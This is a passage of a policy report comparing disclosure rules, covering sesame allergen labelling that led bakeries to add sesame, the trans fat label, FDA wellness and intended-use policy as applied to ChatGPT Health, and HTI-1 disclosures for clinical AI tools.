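The paediatric labelling rules of 1979 and 1994 changed what firms wrote about their drugs but not the drugs themselves. Two American food-labelling rules, however, led companies to change their products. Manufacturers had to print the trans fat content of packaged food from 2006, and many removed the fat. After sesame was classified as a major allergen in 2023, some bakeries started adding it to their bread.

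### Why a bakery would add an allergen

A 2004 law required packaged-food makers to declare on the label any of eight major allergens in their products, including milk, peanuts and wheat. The Food Allergy Safety, Treatment, Education, and Research (FASTER) Act of 2021 added sesame as the ninth, effective 1 January 2023. Makers can name sesame in the ingredient list or in a "Contains" statement next to it, according to the FDA.

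Food makers must separately take steps to prevent what regulators call cross-contact, when an allergen gets into food by accident. For example, sesame seeds left on a conveyor belt after a run of burger buns can end up in the next batch of white bread. A "may contain sesame" warning does not excuse makers from this duty. According to Michigan Public (2023), Eric Dell, president of the American Bakers Association, told Congress that FDA typically expects a recall when a product contains traces of an allergen, even if the label carries such a warning.

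However, stray seeds are a problem only in bread that is meant to have no sesame. If a bakery adds a little sesame to its white bread and lists it as an ingredient, it no longer has to stop seeds from the bun line getting into that bread.

Dell argued that sesame is unusually hard to control because the seeds are small and light and get into places workers can't easily reach. He said not every bakery could set up a separate sesame-free plant, and some had decided adding sesame was the only way to comply. But Califf (2023), then head of FDA, reported in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages* that a number of manufacturers had set aside sesame-free plants, areas or equipment. Food industry experts told the Los Angeles Times (2022) that many manufacturers found it simpler and cheaper to add sesame than to keep it out.

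There had been signs that this might happen. *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling* (Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres, 2025) describes a survey of 59 food companies after the 2004 law. The resulting report predicted that more labels would name allergens that makers had added on purpose. In 2016, according to press reports, Kellogg's planned to add small amounts of peanut flour to several crackers that had contained no peanut.

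### Who added sesame, and how often

Olive Garden and Chick-fil-A announced that they would add small amounts of sesame to some products, and the Los Angeles Times also named Wendy's. The labelling law does not cover most restaurant food, but Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues suggest that the chains' suppliers may have sold the same bread to grocers. Linde (2023), of the patient group FARE, said the Pan-O-Gold Baking Company had told a customer it would start adding sesame. ABC News' *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back on FDA sesame warning* (2024) reports that Bimbo Bakeries USA, which owns Sara Lee and calls itself the country's largest commercial baker, also started adding sesame to some of its products.

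Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues measured how common this was by comparing successive ingredient lists for the same product between 2017 and October 2024. They used a government database of branded foods that covers about 85% of US food and drink sales. More than 95% of the products that ever listed sesame listed it in every version. Among the rest, they found 240 additions of sesame and 182 removals. The law took effect in 2023, when 59% of the additions and half of the removals occurred.

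Their percentages for each type of food give these approximate counts:

| Type of food | Sesame added | Sesame removed |
|--|--|--|
| Breads and buns | 166 | 55 |
| Everything else | 74 | 127 |

Additions of sesame outnumbered removals by three to one in bread, but other foods had considerably more removals than additions. The law therefore seems to have made bread worse for people with a sesame allergy and other foods slightly better.

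About a fifth of the additions were sesame flour, compared with only 1% of the removals. A little sesame flour is unlikely to change how bread tastes or looks, so a baker has little culinary reason to add it. Most of the other additions were seeds, often in small amounts. One store-brand wholewheat loaf kept the same recipe except for added sesame seeds, which were listed last, after the vinegar.

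These are counts of products, so a loaf sold in every state counts the same as one that few people buy. The counts also exclude products that never contained sesame, so they cannot show what share of bread an allergic person can still eat.

The bakers' fear of recalls had some basis. FDA recorded 115 sesame-related recalls between January 2012 and September 2024, 46% of them in 2023. Bakers who add sesame can still face a recall if they leave it off the label. In October 2026 the supermarket chain WinCo recalled hoagie rolls after their manufacturer found that the sesame flour in them was missing from the label (FDA, *WinCo Foods LLC Issues Allergy Alert on Undeclared Sesame in Hoagie Rolls*, 2026). WinCo did not explain why the recipe included sesame flour.

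### What FDA could do about it

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, asked FDA in 2014 to list sesame as a major allergen. In 2023 it petitioned the agency again, to stop companies from adding sesame to avoid the work of preventing cross-contact. Sarah Sorscher of CSPI called the practice "a perverse response to food safety rules", Food Business News reported.

FDA considered adding sesame legal but against the spirit of the law. Califf wrote that FDA did not support the outcome, and that he didn't think anyone had expected the law to leave allergic people with fewer safe products. The agency later added an allergen chapter to its guidance for food makers, a step Food Safety Magazine describes as a response to the trend. The chapter explains how to avoid cross-contact and label food properly, but guidance is not binding, so it could not make the practice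 illegal.

FDA had a stronger legal case when a label listed sesame that was not in the recipe. FDA's warning letter *Bimbo Bakeries USA, Inc* (2024) cited four Sara Lee breads for this, and a Brownberry loaf whose label listed walnuts, almonds and hazelnuts that were not in its recipe. The agency called the labels false or misleading and told Bimbo that labelling was no substitute for preventing cross-contact.

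Bimbo corrected its nut labels but refused to change the sesame ones. It told the FDA that some of its plants made the products with sesame and others without, and that it used the same packaging for both. ABC News reported that the company argued this protected allergic customers best. Shoppers cannot tell which plant a loaf came from, so the warning does protect them when both versions share packaging. But Bimbo could have printed separate packaging for each version, so that allergic people could buy the sesame-free bread.

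The labels on the sesame-free loaves are an example of scope narrowing because they excluded customers with sesame allergies who could have eaten the bread. Bimbo could have made the labels true by adding sesame to every loaf. FDA would then have had no objection, but allergic customers would have been no better off.

### What happened after the trans fat label

Most of the trans fat in American food came from partially hydrogenated oils, which are vegetable oils that manufacturers treat with hydrogen to keep them solid and make them last longer. Trans fat raises LDL ("bad") cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. The FDA proposed a labelling rule in 1999 and issued the final version in 2003. From 1 January 2006, makers of packaged food had to print the grams of trans fat per serving, but the rule did not limit how much they could use.

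The best before-and-after evidence comes from blood samples. In *Plasma trans-fatty acid concentrations in fasting adults declined from NHANES 1999–2000 to 2009–2010*, Vesper, Caudill and colleagues (2017) measured four trans fats in samples from a national health survey. The typical level fell by 54% between the 1999–2000 group of about 1,600 adults and the 2009–2010 group of about 2,500. Blood samples show what people ate, whereas a study of labels can miss people switching to other foods that still contain trans fat.

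Makers could have swapped trans fat for equally unhealthy saturated fat. Mozaffarian, Jacobson and Greenstein (*Food Reformulations to Reduce Trans Fatty Acids*, 2010) checked 83 reformulated supermarket and restaurant products for this swap. Trans fat fell below half a gram per serving in 95% of the supermarket products and 80% of the restaurant ones. Combined trans and saturated fat also fell in about nine out of ten products. The study covered only reformulated products, so it doesn't show how many makers changed their recipes.

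The label was one of several pressures on food companies. A campaigner sued Kraft in 2003 over the trans fat in Oreos, then dropped the case when the company said it was working on a new recipe. In 2005 McDonald's agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it had not properly told customers about delays in changing its cooking oil. Frito-Lay announced in 2002 that it would remove trans fat from some of its best-known snacks, before the FDA issued its final rule. It may have been anticipating the label, but health research and bad publicity also gave companies reasons to act.

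Cities then began to restrict trans fat in restaurants, where the federal label did not apply. New York's limits took effect in 2007 and 2008. In *Change in Trans Fatty Acid Content of Fast-Food Purchases Associated With New York City's Restaurant Regulation*, Angell, Cobb and colleagues (2012) compared thousands of lunchtime purchases at the city's fast-food chains. The average purchase contained 2.9 grams of trans fat in 2007 and 0.5 grams in 2009. Some chains were changing their oil nationally anyway, so the city's rule may not explain the whole drop, but the federal label can't explain much of it because this food did not carry the label.

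The federal ban came too late to explain the fall in the blood samples. FDA decided in 2015 that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and gave makers until 2018 to stop most uses. That leaves the label, lawsuits, publicity and local rules as possible causes. The label was probably a major cause in packaged food, because it applied to the whole industry and restaurant bans did not cover most of those products. But the label took effect nationwide on the same day, so there was no unlabelled group to compare, and nobody can say exactly how much of the 54% fall it caused.

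Labelling still left some trans fat for the ban to remove. Makers could print "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram of trans fat, so someone who ate several servings could get a meaningful amount from food labelled as having none. Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, found these oils in 9% of the top-selling packaged foods they checked, and 84% of those foods listed "0 g" of trans fat on the label.

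### Why the two rules had different results

To remove trans fat, a manufacturer had to find a different oil, adjust the recipe and secure a supply. This could be expensive, but most of the work was over once the new recipe was ready. A bakery that makes both sesame buns and plain bread has to control cross-contact for as long as it makes both. It has to clean the line every time it switches products, and one mistake can lead to a recall. The sesame figures also suggest that cost mattered, because they differ between bread and other foods. Sesame allergy is equally rare among people who buy bread and people who buy soup, but keeping sesame out is especially hard in a bakery.

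Few customers objected to the added sesame. Warren, Chadha and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Severity of Sesame Allergy in the United States*, estimated that 0.23% of Americans had a sesame allergy with convincing symptoms, and that up to 0.49% might have one. A bakery could lose more than half a percent of its sales, because a family with one allergic child may stop buying the bread. Even so, in the earlier cost comparison, *s* would usually be small while *d* was large. Trans fat, by contrast, was bad for nearly everyone who ate it, so a high number on the label could put off any customer who cared about heart disease. A competitor could advertise "0 g trans fat" to all of those customers, while a sesame-free loaf appealed especially to only a small group.

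The trans fat rule also gave manufacturers less choice about what to disclose. They had to print a quantity that a laboratory could check, and apart from the rounding rule, the only way to lower it was to change the food. Under the sesame rule, a bakery could comply by labelling its bread as unsuitable for people with sesame allergies, the group the law was meant to help.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

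An AI developer that must publish the languages it tested is in a similar position to the bakery. Speakers of a small language may be a tiny share of its customers, and most other customers will not care if the developer excludes those speakers. The developer may also have to repeat its tests with each new version of the model, just as a bakery has to keep cleaning its equipment. A rule is more likely to work like the trans fat label if developers must report the same measure for every product and most customers want a better result.

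That kind of measure is harder to design for AI. A gram of trans fat is the same in a biscuit as in a frozen pizza, but a model's error rate depends on the questions in the test and on who asks them. Developers can also train a model to do well on a published test without making it much better in ordinary use. This would be harder to spot than trans fat hidden by rounding, which anyone can check for by looking for partially hydrogenated oil in the ingredient list.

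Sesame labels and AI disclaimers differ in how people respond to them, which limits the comparison. A person with a serious sesame allergy has a strong reason to avoid the labelled bread, so the main harm is having fewer foods to choose from. When a chatbot's developer excludes a language, speakers of that language may keep using the chatbot because the alternatives are no better or because its mistakes are hard to notice. An AI disclaimer can therefore leave far more people exposed to the original problem than a sesame label does.

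Fixing a problem may also be cheaper for AI developers than for food companies. A bakery company has to control sesame separately in every plant that handles it, whereas a developer that improves its model in one language can give the better version to all its users at once. The cost of keeping sesame out of bread is therefore a poor guide to the cost of making an AI system work for a small group.

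## Medical devices and health chatbots sold for non-medical use

A company can sometimes escape medical device law altogether by calling its product non-medical, because that law applies only to products with a medical purpose. The company may need the FDA's permission to sell a sensor for diagnosing disease, but not to sell much the same sensor for fitness. By contrast, a bakery that adds sesame to its bread must still obey food-safety law.

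### How intended use makes a product a device

US law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. An instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Many devices need FDA review before they go on sale. Their makers must also generally follow rules on labelling and manufacturing quality, and report serious injuries to the FDA.

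The maker's description of a product matters a great deal, but FDA does not have to accept it. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a device's intended use depends on the maker's "objective intent", which FDA can infer from labels, advertising, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. A matching regulation covers drugs.

When FDA revised both regulations, it defended this approach in the Federal Register (2021) with a long list of court cases. In a 1992 case about latex surgeons' gloves, a federal court held that a manufacturer could not avoid the law merely by saying it did not intend to sell a device. The court also considered who the real customers were and what they did with the product. In a 1985 case, sellers had labelled cocaine substitutes as incense and "not for drug use", but an appeals court still treated them as drugs. Other sellers have printed "for research only" on cheap substitutes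 for prescription drugs such as Botox. In another case, people sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The court thought the missing label might even strengthen the case against them, because buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for.

Most of those sellers plainly wanted customers to use the product in the forbidden way. Intent is harder to infer when a company merely knows about a use and has not advertised it. Some commenters on the 2021 rule argued that FDA should look mainly or only at promotional claims. FDA replied that companies could then avoid regulation by leaving claims out, or by adding false ones such as "not for human use". It also pointed out that the law uses the word "intended" rather than "claimed". Four Supreme Court justices had made that argument in a dissent in 2000, but the majority left the question open.

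The revision also dealt with a long dispute over whether a company's knowledge of an off-label use shows that it intends that use. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, the old wording seemed to make manufacturers responsible for off-label use just because they knew about it. FDA first proposed to remove that wording in 2015. Under the final version, FDA will not conclude that a company intends a new use for an authorised device solely because the company knows that health care providers use it that way, but FDA can still count that knowledge alongside other evidence.

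This protection covers only products that a company can already sell legally for at least one medical use, and it mentions only use by health care providers. It does not cover a wellness gadget or chatbot that FDA has never authorised and that people use on their own. FDA could therefore cite customers' use of such a product as evidence of its intended use, although the agency does not have to act on that evidence.

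In his 2002 decision on the Pediatric Rule, Judge Kennedy gave disclaimers more weight, holding that a label does not suggest a use it disclaims. But he was considering drugs that went through FDA review for use in adults. Courts have been more willing to ignore a disclaimer when the seller used it to avoid review entirely.

### Laboratory tests "for research use only"

Many chemicals and instruments that laboratories use to analyse blood, tissue or genes carry the label "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." FDA regulations require this label on diagnostic products still in the research phase. The maker can then sell the product without FDA review, because researchers who use it to study a disease are not making decisions about a patient's care.

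Clinical laboratories bought the same products and used them to build tests for patients. Federal rules required these laboratories to check that their tests performed well, so patients had some protection. But FDA had not reviewed the products, and their makers had not claimed that they were fit for diagnosis.

In 2011, the FDA proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers stop selling research-only products to laboratories they knew were using them for diagnosis. This would have enforced the research-only label, but it could also have taken away tests that patients relied on, including some with no approved alternative. After industry and laboratories objected, the FDA dropped the proposal from its final guidance in 2013. It said it would instead consider all the circumstances, such as whether a manufacturer advertised its product for clinical tests or helped a laboratory set one up. A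 manufacturer could therefore often keep selling to a clinical laboratory as long as it did not encourage the clinical use.

### Pulse oximeters for hikers

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors use it to spot patients who are dangerously short of oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, which can make the estimate less accurate.

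In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues measured how often this hid low oxygen levels in hospital patients by comparing oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring reading of 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in about 12% of the measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. The study used hospital oximeters, so it does not show how well the cheaper consumer models work. But since devices made for medical use had this problem, there is little reason to assume that models without FDA review avoid it.

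Shops and websites sell many oximeters for sport or general wellness, and a maker that makes only those claims avoids FDA review. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people bought oximeters to help decide at home whether to go to hospital, which is a medical use. In 2021 FDA warned the public that skin colour and other factors can affect readings, and that it does not review oximeters sold for wellness. In January 2025 the agency proposed that makers test medical oximeters on more people and a wider range of skin colours. The proposal did not cover wellness oximeters, so a maker could avoid the new tests by keeping its claims non-medical. Makers of AI devices face similar questions about whom they tested.

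FDA still treats these products as low risk. Its *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, gives the example of a portable product that measures oxygen during exercise and hiking. FDA reasons that the maker's claim mentions no disease and that the technology is safe without special controls. That is reasonable for a healthy hiker. But the main danger of an oximeter is that a sick person will stay at home because of a wrong reading, and the maker's choice of claim does not reduce that danger.

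The guidance calls for makers to validate any reading that resembles a clinical one, for example through their own tests or published research. But it doesn't require them to include people with dark skin, and the FDA doesn't review the results before the product goes on sale.

### What the wellness policy allows

The wellness policy has two legal bases. In 2016 Congress excluded from the definition of a device software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against other low-risk wellness products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, these include products whose makers claim that a healthy lifestyle may reduce the risk or impact of certain chronic diseases.

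Small differences in wording can decide which rules apply. Under the guidance, a claim that an app helps treat an anxiety disorder is not a wellness claim. But the company may instead say that the same app tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety.

An example in FDA's guidance shows how much a maker can gain by excluding some users. A hypothetical maker sells a wearable blood glucose sensor to people who want to see how food affects them, and says that people with diabetes or pre-diabetes must not use it. FDA accepts this as a wellness claim if the maker has validated the readings. The sensor fails to qualify as a wellness product only because its tiny needles pierce the skin. A sensor that used light instead could qualify with the same exclusion if it met the other conditions, even though people with diabetes have an obvious reason to want one.

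Those other conditions do restrict what makers can sell. A wellness product cannot guide treatment, stand in for an authorised device or claim to be "medical grade". It may tell a user that seeing a professional could help, but may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. The National Law Review, discussing one warning letter, explains that a company's claims and presentation can turn a consumer wellness product into a medical device.

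FDA can also change which products it treats as medical devices. In 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP presented the feature as a wellness tool, but FDA considered it a device because blood pressure is closely tied to diagnosing hypertension. The 2026 guidance lists a wristband that reports blood pressure, pulse and sleep as an acceptable wellness product, as long as the maker validates the blood pressure readings and makes no medical claims.

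FDA staff told industry that the policy's basic principles had not changed and that the agency had only added clarity about sensors. But two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought the changes were more than minor and found it unusual that FDA had made them without asking for public comment. The blood pressure example supports the lawyers, because it shows FDA accepting a kind of product it had objected to only months before.

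The policy also makes it harder for FDA to find out, once a wellness product is on sale, whether people are using it medically and being harmed. FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with device rules, including the duty to report injuries, so it may never hear about a hiking oximeter that misleads someone with pneumonia.

### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, the day after FDA issued the wellness guidance, OpenAI announced a separate health section in its chatbot. The company says in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that the product supports medical care without replacing it and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) described it as OpenAI's biggest push yet into health care.

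OpenAI also reported, based on its own analysis of anonymised conversations, that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The figure includes questions about diet and exercise, so it does not measure how many people want a diagnosis. But if only 1% do, that is more than 2.3 million people a week.

In its marketing, OpenAI invites users to connect their medical records, data from their phones and watches, and apps such as MyFitnessPal. It suggests they ask how their cholesterol is changing, or ask for a summary of recent blood tests before an appointment. It also offers meal ideas for people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. OpenAI describes the result as "support that people can trust".

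None of this proves that OpenAI intends ChatGPT Health for diagnosis. A medical encyclopaedia also explains cholesterol results, and helping someone prepare for an appointment may lead them to better care. But a chatbot can apply general knowledge to one person's records, and the person can keep asking until the answer amounts to a diagnosis. OpenAI says it trained the model to encourage people to see a clinician when they need one, but its announcement doesn't mention any block on questions that seek a diagnosis. FDA's intended-use regulation lets it consider the disclaimer, which supports OpenAI's position, as well as the product's design, marketing and known use, which give FDA some grounds to argue that OpenAI intends the product for diagnosis.

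ChatGPT Health does not clearly fit either of the guidances that FDA had just issued. The wellness policy excludes products that guide treatment or help manage a disease. The other covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps professionals decide how to care for patients. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA considers whether such software supports a professional's judgment and whether the professional can review the basis for its recommendations. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* warns that FDA is more likely to call software a device if it is a "black box" to clinicians. A person using a chatbot at home usually has no clinician there to check its reasoning.

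In practice, FDA has not regulated general chatbots. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that they did not fall under FDA's oversight. By then, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, but none that used generative AI, which writes text or creates images.

Other companies have kept their AI features outside device review. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to ask FDA first. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on FDA matters, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies were choosing functions such as administrative work while waiting for FDA to explain what evidence it would want.

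### Testing a use while disclaiming it

OpenAI added a disclaimer to ChatGPT Health and also changed the product. Over two years it worked with more than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they gave feedback on the models' answers more than 600,000 times across 30 areas of focus. OpenAI says this work shaped how ChatGPT Health explains medical matters and how urgently it tells people to see a clinician.

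OpenAI also built HealthBench, a test that grades a model's answers to realistic health conversations against criteria these physicians wrote, including whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should. When OpenAI published the test in May 2025, its o3 model scored 60%, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o. Those scores predate ChatGPT Health, but they show that OpenAI's models were getting better at answering health questions while the company continued to disclaim diagnosis.

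OpenAI has partly justified the uses it claims for ChatGPT Health. It says its approach helps the model perform well at tasks such as explaining laboratory results and summarising care instructions, and it presents the product as suitable for those tasks. But OpenAI designed the test and chose what to report, and its announcement gave no scores. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz's model of sellers who choose their own tests is a reason to want an outside check. A good score also measures only the quality of the answers, not whether people understand them or get medical care in time.

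A developer can both test and disclaim, although the earlier cost comparison treated these as alternatives. With the same hypothetical figures, testing alone costs $4 million and leaves $1 million in expected liability, for a total of $5 million. Adding a disclaimer that removes 80% of that liability but drives away 2% of revenue lowers the total to $4.6 million. Disclaiming alone costs $1.4 million, so the developer would choose to do both if better answers brought in more than $3.2 million in extra revenue. A company that wants hundreds of millions of people to trust its chatbot may well expect far more than that.

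A developer that disclaims a use may still test its product for that use, but the developer decides how much testing is enough. A company seeking FDA authorisation for a diagnostic device has to persuade the agency that its testing is sufficient, whereas OpenAI can change its tests or stop publishing them.

### A lawsuit over medical advice

In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

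These are allegations, and one case cannot show how often ChatGPT gives bad advice or how often it helps someone get care sooner. But a disclaimer does little to prevent the kind of harm alleged. Someone who believes a chatbot has explained their symptoms may see no need for a doctor, even if the company says elsewhere that the product is not for diagnosis.

The suit may also help show how much liability such a disclaimer removes, which is *d* in the cost comparison. Whether FDA could treat ChatGPT as a device is a separate question, because a court can hold a company responsible for an injury whether or not its product is a device. Other suits against OpenAI, over self-harm and harm to minors, raise a similar question about its usage policies.

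### Access to useful tools and the lack of outside review

One argument for light regulation is that chatbots can help people who find it hard to see a doctor. A chatbot can explain a confusing test result at any hour, and someone who cannot afford an appointment may have no other source of advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that generative AI devices could improve diagnosis and widen access to care in underserved communities. The Chamber, a business lobby, warns that badly designed rules could delay helpful products and discourage investment. Former FDA commissioner Martin Makary similarly said the January guidances would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

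For patients, the alternative to a chatbot is often no advice at all, so requiring full device review for every health question could do harm. Even the wellness oximeter might prompt someone with light skin and a low reading to go to hospital earlier, although it could falsely reassure someone with dark skin.

Current law rewards companies for avoiding medical claims. Seeking approval for a diagnostic chatbot involves a costly review with few precedents, but a company that disclaims diagnosis can launch immediately and may attract many of the same users. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive. As a result, people could rely most on products that no regulator has reviewed for medical use.

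Kellie Owens, who studies medical ethics at New York University, told MedTech Dive that general chatbots were among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. She said large academic hospitals examine the AI tools they use, but people at home have no such help. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. His proposal would stop a company from avoiding scrutiny just by changing its claims, but it would also cover many products that seldom give medical advice.

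FDA has begun to consider new rules. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. FDA stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a change of policy. The proposed approach would suit chatbots better than a division between medical and wellness claims, because software that explains a term is less risky than software that tells someone to skip the hospital.

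However, the proposal would apply only to products that already count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA did not explain which generative AI functions do. Deciding this is especially difficult for software that, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, may accept open-ended questions and give different answers to similar ones. A maker can describe a narrow purpose for such software, but users can easily go beyond it.

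FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. A pilot programme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. This approach could partly address the access argument, because patients would not have to wait for a full review and FDA would still learn how the product performed. But a company that has disclaimed medical use does not have to take part.

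Patients, health care providers and companies sent FDA hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups wanted developers to be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Comments closed on 19 October 2026, but binding changes could be a long way off. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that key guidance took several more years.

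## Which patients clinical AI was tested on

Patients decide whether to ask a chatbot about their health, but they seldom know which AI tools their hospital uses. Many of these tools run inside the hospital's electronic record system. A sepsis model, for example, checks for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. It may work well on patients like those in its training data but badly in a hospital whose patients are older or sicker.

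Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required sellers of medical record software to tell hospitals which patients clinical AI tools are for and how the tools performed in tests. A second rule, HTI-5, will end that requirement on 28 December 2026.

### What HTI-1 made developers disclose

Both rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a federal certification programme for record software. Developers can sell software without certification, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey cited in the Federal Register, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having a certified system.

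HTI-1 covers software that learns patterns from training data and uses them to support decisions, for instance by making a prediction or recommendation. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide for developers, lists 31 facts, or "source attributes", that must accompany each tool. Developers have to name the intended patients and users, and say whether the tool is meant to inform or replace a clinician's decision. Under "cautioned out-of-scope use", they must describe the tasks, situations or populations for which they advise against using the tool, along with its known risks and limitations.

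The developer must also report on external validation, which means testing a tool on data from a different source than its training data. The developer must say where the test took place, who ran it, how it was done and how well the patients represented different demographic groups.

Besides disclosure, HTI-1 requires developers to analyse each tool's risks and take steps to reduce them. The analysis must cover eight characteristics, including validity, fairness and safety. Developers choose their own method and send a summary to the body that certifies their software.

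### Where "not available" is an acceptable answer

The regulation calls for information on 20 of the 31 facts. For the other 11, the software must indicate to users when no information is available.

| What the facts describe | Number of facts | Can the developer say it has no information? |
|--|--|--|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | No |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | No |
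| Cautioned out-of-scope use, known risks and limitations | 2 | No |
| Training data and input variables | 4 | No |
| Efforts to make the output fair and reduce bias | 2 | No |
| External validation | 4 | Yes |
| Performance | 5 | For 3: validity and fairness on outside data, and effects on patients' health |
| Monitoring | 4 | For 2: validity and fairness on local data |
| Updates and corrections | 2 | Yes |

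The only test results a developer must supply are for validity and fairness on data from the same source as the training data. This is usually the easiest test to do well on, because the patients resemble those the model learned from. A developer that has never tested its tool on data from another source can comply by naming the intended patients, cautioning against use in others and marking external validation as unavailable.

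ONC also lets developers choose how to measure validity and fairness, so they can pick an easy test, as sellers can in DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz's economic model. For example, the developer of a sepsis model could report how well it ranks patients by risk without reporting how many cases it would miss at the alert threshold hospitals use.

In September 2024, ONC told developers to write "Unknown" whenever a source attribute was unavailable, which seems to extend the exception beyond the 11 facts in the regulation. ONC had good reason to do this, because some widely used tools, such as the standard estimate of kidney function, rely on formulas from old medical papers, and the company selling the software may lack access to the original patient data. ONC expected developers to look for the information before writing "Unknown" and to fill it in if they found it later.

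Even a blank field in a disclosure can help buyers, who could easily overlook the missing information if there were no field for it. A hospital committee comparing two sepsis models can see that only one has an external test, and can ask the other developer why. But a hospital is unlikely to replace its whole record system because one tool has a blank field, so the developer may lose little revenue by leaving it blank.

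Some tools are not covered by the requirement. Developers decide whether their software meets ONC's definition of a predictive tool, and ONC does not check individual products. Also, unless a health record company supplies another firm's tool as part of its own product, it doesn't have to describe that tool, even if the tool uses data from the company's software and shows its results on the same screen.

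### What hospitals knew about their tools

Epic is the largest American seller of hospital record software, with 42% of the acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. It has trained its own models to predict sepsis, sudden deterioration and readmission within 30 days. Before HTI-1, Epic's documents for 12 of its widely used models consistently stated the intended clinical use, but they reported external validation half the time or less. The same was true of results by race, ethnicity or sex.

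*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it generated alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic's own figures had suggested much better performance. The hospital could not have learned about this poor performance from a statement that the tool was for adult hospital patients, although that statement would have been accurate.

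Hospitals could run such tests themselves, but many do not. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites a survey in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. In another survey it cites, of hospitals that had adopted AI, 70.7% assessed accuracy and 56.9% assessed bias. The two surveys cover different groups of hospitals, so the higher figures in the second do not show that testing improved.

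The hospitals that depend most on vendors for AI tools are the least likely to test them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a survey in which 79% of hospitals reported getting predictive tools from their electronic health record vendor, 59% from other companies and 54% from their own staff. Many used more than one source. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own tools, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. A small independent hospital that buys its tools from its record vendor would therefore benefit most from the vendor's test results.

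Outsiders can't easily find out what developers wrote under HTI-1. The software only has to show the 31 facts to a limited set of users each hospital selects, so there is no public collection of entries. Hospitals can also edit the entries and add their own results. If many developers cautioned against use in certain patients and left the external tests blank, neither the public nor most researchers could easily tell. The entries also don't record whether doctors still used a tool in patients its developer had cautioned against.

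### Model cards that hospitals can ask for

Health organisations were designing labels for AI tools before HTI-1 took effect. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) made its first "Model Facts" label for Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model, and ONC cited the label several times in HTI-1. DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes an updated version that covers the rule's requirements.

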